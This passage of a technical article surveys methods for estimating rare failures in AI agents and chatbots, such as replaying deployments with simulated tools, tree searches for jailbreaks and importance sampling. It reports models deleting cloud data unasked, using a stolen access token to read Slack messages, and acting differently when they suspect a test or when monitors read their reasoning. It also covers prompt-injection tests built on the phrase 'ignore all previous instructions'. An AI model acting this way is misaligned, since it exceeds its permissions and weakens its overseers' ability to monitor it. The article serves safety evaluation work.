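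Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For those eleven, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common faults such as overcompliance and invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and serious failures.

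### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. The files and services the original agent used have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses. In the notation used earlier, this replaces e, the environment's probability of giving each response, with the second model's estimate.

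They tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To judge realism, they showed a model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The simulated version passed as the real one only 11.6% of the time at first. They then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical tool call could get an identical answer;
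- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable store of past tool calls and their responses;
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing.

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it was about 42%. A simulation that is indistinguishable on average may still be wrong in the cases that matter. The original trajectory helps least when the new model does something its predecessor didn't do, so the simulator has to invent the consequences. Many of the failures of interest come from such unusual actions.

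There is some evidence that the forecasts hold in real work. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one case, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. With counts this large, the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour the monitor missed. Neither model received a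 flag in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate as high as one such action in 18,000 tasks.

### What a single turn leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates one turn, meaning everything the model does between one user message and the next. All earlier turns come from the old model. A real trajectory of the new model would contain its own earlier choices and the user's reactions to them, which could lead to situations the old model never reached.

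Suppose a new agent falsely reports success in 1% of its turns. After a false report, it tampers with the logs in half of its later turns to hide what it did. Its predecessor never made false reports. In real use, about 8% of ten-turn conversations would include tampering. A simulation would detect the false reports but no tampering, because no prefix from the predecessor's conversations contains a false report for the new agent to hide.

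Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is reassuring about common faults in ordinary chats, most of which don't depend on a long series of earlier turns, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, where one mistake can lead to another. Simulating more turns also requires a model to simulate the user as well as the tools, and any errors in those simulations accumulate.

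### When the model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that the agent acts the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in real use. If something in the context reveals the test, the agent's choices come from a different distribution. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of tasks it believes are real and never in tasks it believes are tests. If it believes that 90% of test tasks and 5% of real tasks are tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.1%, but its failure rate in real use will be 0.95%. More rollouts would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

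Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were to GPT-5.2. They asked one copy of the model to classify whole trajectories as tests or real use, and had others search the reasoning in each trajectory for signs of suspicion:

| Source of trajectories | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
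| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", gave the tests away. In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas a candidate model has to continue another model's, often with simulated tools. When OpenAI replayed the internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of trajectories and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, though that check can't detect a suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

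The bias can run in either direction, because a model may behave well if it expects a grader or carelessly if it believes that nothing in the environment is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into this problem with Astra, which attacked outside software projects in simulated hacking exercises and often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake. The institute could not determine how much this affected Astra's actions. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

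A falling failure rate can be ambiguous. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. It argues that testing before release can't determine whether they have, and that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

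## Searching the agent's more probable trajectories

Direct sampling often repeats trajectories. More than a third of the 20-step agent's rollouts are the same safe trajectory, and each repeat takes as much compute as the first run. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can avoid this by treating the possible trajectories as a tree, following each branch once and adding up the probabilities of the unsafe trajectories. A real agent's tree is too large to explore fully, so the tester usually ignores branches whose probability falls below a set threshold.

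### The most probable path to a bad state

The approach comes from probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state. Engineers describe the system as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. For a language model, a state is the text so far, and each move adds one token.

Finding the most probable path to a bad state is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a map. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so if a move with probability p has length −log p, the most probable path is the shortest one. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for planning routes, will find it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this method to a small model that writes manufacturing plans, which should shape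 a part before finishing its surface. The test used a version trained on 1% of the data and the part for which that version was most likely to get the order wrong. The most probable faulty plan began with grinding, a finishing operation. It had a probability of 0.0035, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

The most probable paths to failure can account for less of the total risk than many improbable paths combined. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives an example with two routes to failure. The left route has a total probability of 0.4, mostly in a few fairly probable paths. The right route has a total of 0.6, spread over a great many paths with probabilities of 0.006 or less. The six most probable paths all go left, but repairing everything on that side would still leave a failure probability of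 at least 0.6. The paper therefore groups similar paths and ranks the groups by total probability. An agent that can word the same destructive plan in thousands of ways presents the same problem.

### Bounds from an unfinished tree

A tester who stops early can still say something definite about μ by keeping track of the branches left unexamined. If the unsafe trajectories found so far have a total probability of U, and the unexamined branches have a total of D, then

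U ≤ μ ≤ U + D.

The lower limit is often the more useful one. If U is above zero, the agent can fail, but if U is zero, μ may still be as high as D. Spieker and colleagues report this caveat with their own results. Once the planning model had seen 10% of the data, they found no wrongly ordered plans in the branches they kept, but they could not rule them out in the branches they dropped.

Trees can also become large. The planning model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and its well-trained versions produced trees of about 16 to 18 states. A model that writes chemical formulas, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, produced trees that averaged 13,150 states. Each of these took about eight minutes to build, even though no branch could exceed 20 tokens.

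BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, always extends the most probable unfinished sequence next. They prove that no method that extends one sequence per model call can examine every sequence above a given probability cutoff in fewer calls. Their tests covered responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens, and they acknowledge that the number of sequences grows very rapidly as responses get longer.

The search order doesn't affect whether a lower limit on the probability of harm is valid. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer the search towards harmful text, using a direction in the model's internal activations that they associate with harm. They count each harmful response at its probability under the unsteered model, so the lower limit holds however badly the steering works. They also assume that a harmful beginning stays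 harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop there and count all possible continuations at once.

For the 20-step agent, this assumption greatly reduces the work. A tester could follow only the usual trajectory and look at the 500 alternatives to each action. Deleting the database is irreversible, so the full probability of each destructive alternative counts toward μ, whatever the agent would have done next. With twenty model calls, about as many as one rollout takes, the tester could prove that μ is at least 0.0013, roughly two thirds of the true value. The upper limit would be 0.64, because the tester would not have followed any of the harmless alternatives. A real agent's action usually spans many tokens, so a single model call can't list all the alternatives.

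Even a very shallow tree can show which prompts deserve more testing. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) kept at most two next tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, a scheme adapted from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). Four small models all refused 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but within the trees the probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are rough because the judge assessed only eight tokens. To check them, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of a request and a jailbreak template. The trees' ranking of the combinations correlated with the sampled rates at 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model.

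### The jailbreak oracle and its cutoff

A fixed cutoff would rule out nearly all long responses. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, proposed a cutoff that allows for length. Their "jailbreak oracle problem" fixes a model, a prompt, a decoding strategy and a judge, and asks whether any harmful response is at least as probable as the cutoff. For a response of n tokens, the cutoff is

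τ(n) = ε · Lₙ,

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a response drawn from the model, counting only responses of at least n tokens. The tester chooses ε. At 10⁻⁴, the search considers responses down to one ten-thousandth of this average.

If the search finds a harmful response above the cutoff, called a witness, anyone can read it and recompute its probability. A negative answer is weaker, and the 2025 paper calls it "inherently provisional". The later version, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, distinguishes a search that has examined everything above the cutoff from one that ran out of time. A completed search rules out any single harmful response above the cutoff, as far as the judge can tell, but it doesn't limit the total probability of the harmful responses below the cutoff.

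### The 20-step agent under a likelihood budget

The 20-step agent shows how much a budget can leave out. Treat each action as one token. A trajectory with probability P comes up with probability P, so the average probability is the sum of P² over all trajectories:

L₂₀ = (0.95² + 500 × 0.0001²)²⁰ ≈ 0.1285.

Almost all of this comes from the single most probable trajectory, whose probability is 0.36. The other 64% of the agent's rollouts each have a probability below 0.00004, less than one three-thousandth of L₂₀. The "average" is therefore far above the probability of most of what the agent does, and the choice of ε matters a great deal:

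| ε | Cutoff τ(20) | Trajectories above it | Covered mass | Share of μ found | Unsafe rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00013 | 1 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.000013 | 10,001 | 74% | 38% | 0.0010 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000000039 | 47.5 million | 92% | 76% | 0.0016 |

The last column divides the unsafe probability found by the covered mass. The true value is 0.0020.

With a budget of 10⁻³, the search includes only the usual trajectory, which is safe, so the agent gets a perfect score. At 10⁻⁴, the search also includes every trajectory with exactly one unusual action, and the reported failure rate is about half the true rate. Each unusual action is another chance to delete the database, so trajectories with several of them fail more often, and the budget excludes those first. The search would overestimate the failure rate of an agent whose most probable trajectories were its most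 dangerous.

The search also needs about 95,000 model calls to cover the 10,001 trajectories, even when it computes shared beginnings only once. The same number of calls would produce 4,750 ordinary rollouts, which would include nine or ten failures on average and give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with a relative error of about a third. Repeating the search would give the same estimate each time, which is half the true rate.

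Top-p decoding at 0.9 would rule out the destructive action and reduce the tree to one branch, so the search would correctly classify the agent as safe. Enumeration works best when the decoding strategy leaves the agent few choices.

ε is not a frequency, although *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* describes an ε of 10⁻⁴ as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. For the 20-step agent, a trajectory exactly at the cutoff for this ε would appear once in about 78,000 runs. Lₙ is usually far smaller for a response of hundreds of tokens, so a witness at the cutoff might never appear again, even if failures of the same kind are common.

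### What the oracle found, and why

BOA, the search program for the oracle problem, begins by drawing ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it keeps a queue of partial responses and extends the most promising one first. To rate a partial response, it generates ten continuations of 200 tokens, and a judge scores how close each comes to fulfilling the harmful request. For the first 20 tokens of a response, BOA gives every token within the budget an equal chance, because choosing by the model's own probabilities would mostly produce refusals.

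The 2026 study ran BOA on 128 harmful requests to eight open models, with an ε of 10⁻⁴ and ten minutes per request. It compared BOA with direct sampling and with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step. All three methods processed the same number of tokens. The figures below are the numbers of requests for which each method found a harmful response, calculated from the study's percentages.

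| Model | Direct sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 117 | 108 | 122 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 18 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 6 | 4 | 10 |

BOA found more than sampling on every model, though on five of the eight the difference was only three or four requests. Beam search, which most favours probable responses, did slightly worse than sampling overall. This suggests that BOA's advantage comes from its unusual opening tokens and the judge's guidance, and that favouring probable responses contributed little.

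Lowering the cutoff also helped BOA find harmful responses to more requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found them for 16 requests with an ε of 1, 31 with 10⁻⁴ and 40 with 10⁻⁸. The cutoff is approximate because the study estimated Lₙ from answers to harmless requests. Those answers are probably more varied than refusals, which would make the cutoff lower than the definition requires.

Negative results were often inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search timed out on 89 of the 128 requests and examined everything above the cutoff on only eight. For the 70B model, it timed out on 53 and finished without finding anything on 58. The larger model had fewer plausible tokens at each step (1.77 on average, against 2.33) and wrote shorter refusals (about 12 tokens, against 23). At those averages, the search tree would have about 950 paths for the 70B model and about 280 million for the 8B model. BOA judged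 fewer than 10,000 sequences per prompt, even after the team had made it about ten times faster. The study therefore describes BOA as a tool for falsification and states that a search that finds nothing does not prove a model safe.

### Extending the search to agents

An agent may write hundreds of tokens before it calls a tool, so a search that stops to judge every token might never reach the first call. Lin and colleagues changed BOA to work in larger pieces. The version for agents works as follows:

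1. From the current text, it samples up to ten continuations of four tokens, called chunks. Each chunk becomes a branch and gets chunks of its own, which produces a "chunk tree" for one turn of the agent.
2. It drops branches that fall outside the likelihood budget.
3. It writes five trial continuations of 100 tokens from each remaining branch, and a judge scores them.
4. It chooses which branch to extend next. Near the start of a turn it favours variety, and later it favours branches that look dangerous.
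5. When a turn ends in a tool call, it runs the tool and starts a new chunk tree from the response. The linked trees form a "block tree", which it explores one level at a time. It continues only from a sample of the safe endings of each turn.
6. It passes the scores back towards the root. Each branching point gets the average score of its branches, weighted by their probabilities.

Tool calls that would not run count as safe without going to the judge. The final result is the safety score:

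S = (total probability of safe trajectories within the budget) / (total probability of all trajectories within the budget).

S would equal 1 − μ only if trajectories outside the budget failed at the same rate as those inside. In the 20-step example with an ε of 10⁻⁴, trajectories outside the budget fail more than four times as often as those the search covers.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of risky agent tasks, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. They chose the prompts after running all four models with greedy decoding, and included some on which all the models were safe, some on which all were unsafe and some on which they differed. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often the models fail on the whole benchmark. The paper's sampling rule, six prompts from each of eight risk categories, would give 48 prompts,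 not 72.

Qwen2.5 32B had a mean score of 0.53 and Llama-3.1 70B had 0.52. Llama-3.1 70B scored only 0.88 even on prompts where all four greedy runs were safe. On prompts where the greedy verdicts differed, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.18.

A second experiment used seven prompt-injection attacks, in which text the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. One defence told the agent not to trust such instructions, and the other added general safety reminders. The last column shows the undefended agents' scores after Lin and colleagues removed a phrase telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions.

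| Model | No defence | Specific defence | General defence | No defence, phrase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.679 |

Removing the phrase made the attack stronger against every model, perhaps because safety training has taught models to recognise the phrase. With only seven attacks, one attack can change a mean by up to 0.14, so the small drop for Llama-3.1 8B under the general defence may be noise.

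BOA used an average of 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama-3.1 70B, 6,700 for Qwen2.5 14B and 12,800 for Qwen2.5 32B. Lin and colleagues estimate that BOA takes as much compute as 10 to 20 ordinary samples for most models. Llama-3.1 8B used 92,900 tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and trying again. The average time per prompt ranged from 122 to 358 seconds.

### Search against sampling at equal cost

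Lin and colleagues argue that agent safety should be measured "by search, not sampling". Their agent experiments compare BOA with a single greedy run per prompt. The results show that one greedy run misses failures, but any method that examines more trajectories could show the same.

The fairer comparison is with 10 to 20 rollouts, which would use the same amount of compute. Fifteen rollouts have a 96% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 20% of the time, and a 14% chance of revealing one that occurs 1% of the time. The low average scores suggest that many failures on these prompts are common. Search could have a real advantage in finding rarer failures, but the results give scores for whole prompts and don't show how probable the individual unsafe trajectories were. The single-response study compared methods using equal compute, and its results make it plausible that search also has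 an advantage for agents. However, those results are about finding at least one failure and don't show whether the safety score is an accurate estimate.

BOA also depends on sampling. It can extend only the chunks it draws, and it rates them with sampled continuations. Suppose it drew ten actions at each step of the 20-step agent's usual path and merged the duplicates. It would have a 2% chance of drawing the destructive action at least once, and the judge can't steer the search towards an action that was never drawn. If BOA kept drawing until it had ten different actions at each step, the chance would rise to about 30%.

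BOA also misses some failures because it treats the environment as deterministic. If a backup service times out once in a thousand calls, and the agent deletes the original files after a timeout, BOA will probably receive a normal reply and explore only what follows from it. Even if BOA receives the timeout, the probability it calculates for that trajectory won't include the one-in-a-thousand chance of the timeout.

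The paper describes the score inconsistently. Its definition weights trajectories by probability, but the experimental section describes the score as the fraction of explored trajectories that are safe. If a search finds one safe trajectory with a probability of 0.5 and nine unsafe ones with a probability of 0.001 each, the weighted score is 0.98 and the simple fraction is 0.1. The simple fraction would also fall as the search got better at finding unsafe trajectories. The text and the pseudocode give different rules for dropping branches, and the paper doesn't report the value of ε it used. It is also unclear how comparable the scores are across models, since BOA generated 84 times as many tokens for Llama-3.1 8B as for the 70B model. The unsafe trajectories it found are stronger evidence than the scores, which are best read as rough rankings.

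BEAVER's comparison with sampling has a different weakness, which is that the sampling method ignored how often toxic responses came up. On a toxicity test, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky (a violation probability above 10%) as the sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer model calls. But the sampling method also had to give limits that hold with certainty, so it could count each distinct response only for its own probability. Simply counting the toxic samples does much better if 95% confidence is enough. On the average prompt, BEAVER showed that Gemma-3-12B gave a toxic response at least 68% of the time. At that rate, ten samples would contain four or more toxic responses in 98% of tests, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%. Ten samples take at most 320 model calls, while BEAVER used 595 on average to reach limits that are certain.

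Following probable paths clearly beats counting samples on at least one task. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reproduce passages from their training data, allowing for small changes. Llama 2 7B reproduced one passage from *The Great Gatsby* about 1% of the time. A modified beam search recovered 89% of the rate estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much compute as 20 samples. Sampling 20 times had found no matches. Memorised text is highly probable at every step, so the search rarely drops it. The same method would suit an agent failure that nearly always takes the same form, such as copying a particular password.

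Even for memorised text, measuring the probability of only one output understates the risk. Another model, Llama 1 13B, had a 0.14 probability of producing a passage's exact wording, and a 0.36 probability of producing either that wording or one of two close variants.

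## Importance sampling and its errors

Direct sampling spends nearly all its runs on safe trajectories, and a search for probable trajectories misses the improbable ones that may make up most of μ. Importance sampling avoids both problems by running a modified agent that fails often, then correcting the count for the modification. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the technique back at least to calculations of nuclear shielding in 1950. It can reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of hundreds, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

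### The estimator

The proposal is the distribution that the tester samples from in place of the deployed agent. Write Q(τ) for a trajectory's probability under the proposal and P(τ) for its probability under the deployed agent. Multiplying and dividing each term in the definition of μ by Q(τ) changes nothing, so

μ = the sum of Q(τ) × [P(τ) / Q(τ)] × J(τ) over all trajectories τ.

This is the average value of [P(τ) / Q(τ)] × J(τ) over runs of the proposal. The tester can therefore run the proposal N times and compute

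μ̂ = (1/N) × the sum of w(τᵢ) × J(τᵢ) over the N runs, where w(τ) = P(τ) / Q(τ).

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the proposal produces a certain unsafe trajectory 50 times as often as the deployed agent does, each appearance counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every unsafe trajectory that the deployed agent can produce. A proposal with top-p or top-k decoding may break this condition, because truncation gives some tokens zero probability. The proposal does not need to produce safe trajectories, because they add nothing to the sum.

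Some versions of the method divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which is necessary when the tester knows P only up to a constant factor. Hesterberg advises against this for small probabilities, because the weights of safe runs then affect the answer. In his test on an event with a probability of 1%, the plain estimator's mean squared error was about 36 times smaller than direct sampling's. With one proposal he tried, dividing by the sum made the error 1.7 times larger than direct sampling's.

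The best possible proposal is the deployed agent conditioned on failure:

Q*(τ) = P(τ) × J(τ) / μ.

The ideal proposal produces only unsafe trajectories, in the same proportions as the deployed agent does. Every weight equals μ, so a single run gives μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it shows what to aim for. For the 20-step agent, the ideal proposal deletes the database with a probability of 5% at the first step. If it hasn't deleted the database before step 11, it does so at that step with a probability of 10%, and if it still hasn't before step 20, the probability is 100%. After a deletion, it returns to the agent's ordinary behaviour.

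### Too few failures or uneven weights

A real proposal can fall short of the ideal because it still fails too rarely, or because it produces some failures too often relative to others. Yang and colleagues separate the two. Let r be the proposal's own failure probability, and let v be the variance of the weights among its failures, divided by the square of their mean. Then

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + v/r].

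The first term measures how rare failures are, and the second measures how much their weights vary. In direct sampling, r equals μ and every weight is 1, so v is zero and only the first term remains.

Suppose the tester raises the 20-step agent's probability of deleting the database from 0.0001 to 0.05 at every step, and scales down the probabilities of the other actions so that the total stays 1. Then 64% of runs fail. The scarcity term is 0.56 and the unevenness term is 1.09, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 165 runs, compared with about 50,000 for direct sampling.

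The weights are uneven because runs sampled from this proposal often delete the database more than once, which the deployed agent almost never does. About 38% of runs contain exactly one deletion, and each of these has a weight of 0.0053. Another 26% contain two or more, with weights of 0.00001 or less, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The tester can avoid this by stopping each run at the first deletion and weighting only the steps up to that point, which reduces the number of runs needed to about 70.

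### Why long tasks are hard

An importance weight is a product with one factor for each step:

w(τ) = [p(a₁ | h₁) / q(a₁ | h₁)] × [p(a₂ | h₂) / q(a₂ | h₂)] × …

where q is the proposal's probability of choosing the action. If the proposal changes only the agent's choices, the environment's probabilities appear in both P and Q and cancel. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a website was to time out, but does need the exact probability of every token the agent wrote. An outside auditor who sees only the agent's text can't calculate the weights.

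Small differences between p and q multiply over a long trajectory. Suppose the weight of each token has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tokens are independent, the mean squared weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Most runs then have weights far below 1, and a few runs with very large weights keep the average at 1.

The 20-step agent shows the same effect if its task grows to 200 steps. Its failure probability rises to about 0.02, so direct sampling needs only about 5,000 runs for a 10% error. With a deletion probability of 0.05 at every step, importance sampling needs about 266,000 runs if the tester plays out and weights every step. Under this proposal, the agent deletes the database ten times in an average run, and almost none of its failures resemble the deployed agent's. Lowering the deletion probability to 0.005 brings the number of runs back down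 to about 166. A long task therefore needs a proposal that changes each step less, or changes only the steps that matter.

Owen (2018), in the lectures *Monte Carlo*, estimates the probability that a software project takes more than 70 days. The project has ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average. Making all ten tasks four times as long gave a useless estimate, in which one of the 10,000 runs held 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimate of 0.000032, with a standard error of about 1% of its value. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with direct sampling.

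Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general rule for how many runs a proposal needs. The number is roughly e raised to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one. This divergence is the average of the logarithm of w/μ over failures as the deployed agent produces them, and the rule holds if the logarithm doesn't vary too much from one failure to another. For the 20-step agent, the rule gives about 3 runs for the proposal that uses 0.05 at every step and 500 for direct sampling. These are rough thresholds below which an estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and reducing the error to 10% takes many more runs. The divergence tends to grow in proportion to a trajectory's length, so the number of runs can grow exponentially with length.

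*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. As failures become rarer, the estimate's relative error goes to zero only if the number of runs grows faster than w/μ for the failures that the deployed agent typically produces. The required number of runs therefore depends on the weights of the deployed agent's failures, which may differ greatly from the failures that the proposal produces.

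### A proposal that misses most of the danger

Now suppose the tester raises the deletion probability to 0.5 at the first step and leaves the other 19 steps alone. Half of all runs fail, but this rate is misleading because only 5% of the deployed agent's failures begin with a deletion at the first step. The proposal makes the other 95% half as common as they are in the deployed agent's runs.

A failure at the first step has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A run that passes the first step and fails later has a weight of 2.0, which is 10,000 times larger, but only about one run in 1,050 goes this way. In 83% of tests with 200 runs, the tester sees no later failures. About 100 runs fail, all with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is

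μ̂ ≈ (100 × 0.0002) / 200 = 0.0001.

The true value is 0.0020, twenty times higher. The tester would calculate a relative error of 7% from the observed weights and see nothing wrong.

In the other 17% of tests, at least one later failure appears. One such failure raises the estimate to about 0.010, five times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but no test of 200 runs produces an estimate near 0.0020.

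| | Direct sampling | 0.05 at every step | 0.5 at the first step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 0.2% | 64% | 50% |
| Weights of the failures | 1 | 0.0053 or almost 0 | 0.0002 or 2.0 |
| Runs for a 10% relative error | 50,000 | 165 | 95,000 |

Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives some unsafe trajectories too little probability relative to how often the deployed agent produces them. A theorem in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how under-coverage can go undetected. In the example, a normally distributed quantity is dangerous when it is very high or very low, but the proposal is centred on the high values. Unless the number of runs is enormous, the estimate will be close to the probability of the high values alone, and the error calculated from the sample will not show that the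 probability of the low values is missing.

### What effective sample size can't show

Testers commonly judge a set of weights by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

nₑ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals N, the number of runs, when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. In Owen's first attempt at the software project, it was 4.9 out of 10,000, which correctly indicated that the estimate was worthless.

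A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one proves little. In 200 runs of the 20-step agent, counting only the failures, the proposal with 0.05 at every step has an effective sample size of about 76. The proposal with 0.5 at the first step only usually scores higher, at about 100, even though it misses 95% of the danger. Its score falls to about 1 if one of the later failures happens to appear, so the diagnostic reveals the problem only after the test has found an example of what it was missing.

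Including the weights of the safe runs doesn't help here, because the effective sample size over all 200 runs is about 72 for the better proposal and 100 for the worse one.

The variance calculated from the sample has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis call it inherently unreliable for deciding whether an estimate has converged. According to Yang and colleagues, the error is worst when coverage is worst because the proposal rarely produces the unsafe trajectories that contribute most to the true variance, so a sample is unlikely to contain them.

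An independent set of ordinary rollouts can reveal the error. If μ were 0.0001, 5,000 ordinary rollouts of the 20-step agent would produce at least one failure about 40% of the time, and hardly ever more than three. They would in fact produce about ten. But this check takes several times 1/μ rollouts, so it is practical only for failures common enough to measure by direct sampling.

### Defensive mixtures

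Hesterberg proposed a safeguard against very large weights. For each run, the tester uses the deployed agent with probability λ and the proposal the rest of the time. If Q₀ is the original proposal, the combined one is

Q(τ) = λ × P(τ) + (1 − λ) × Q₀(τ).

Since Q(τ) is never less than λ × P(τ), no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The tester has to calculate Q(τ) from both parts for every run, whichever part produced it. Owen notes that using only the probability from the part that produced the run gives higher variance.

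For the good proposal with 0.05 at every step, a λ of 0.1 raises the number of runs required from 165 to about 194. This increase is small compared with the number of runs saved when the proposal is bad. If the tester had made the 20-step agent delete the database at the first step 99.9% of the time, a 10% error would have taken about 47 million runs, but a λ of 0.1 would reduce that to about 470,000.

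That is still nine times as many as direct sampling. A defensive mixture guarantees only that rare failures need no more than about 1/λ times as many runs as under direct sampling. It does not help find a failure mode (a group of failures that go wrong in the same way) that the proposal overlooks. For example, the proposal with 0.5 at the first step is already a defensive mixture, equivalent to running the deployed agent about half the time and, the other half, an agent that always begins by deleting the database. Its weights never exceed 2, but it still misses the later failures in most tests.

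Testers who know of several failure modes can add a component to the proposal distribution for each. Owen mentions a study of an electrical grid with around 5,000 ways to fail. For an agent, one component might make deletions more likely and another might make leaked passwords more likely. A proposal designed for only one of these could give very poor estimates of the other. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a proposal reduced the variance of the estimate of a tail probability by a factor of 37 but increased the variance of the estimate of the average by a factor of 1,433.

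### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

For a complicated system, testers rarely know in advance which changes will cause realistic failures. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997, learns them from earlier runs. The tester first chooses a family of possible proposals, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and a score that measures how close a run came to failure. The algorithm then works as follows:

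1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the system's ordinary behaviour.
2. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, often between 1% and 20%, counts as dangerous. The threshold never goes beyond the real definition of failure.
3. Give each dangerous run its importance weight, and choose the member of the family that makes these weighted runs most probable.
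4. Repeat with the new proposal. As its runs become more dangerous, the temporary threshold moves towards the real one.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and use it to estimate μ.

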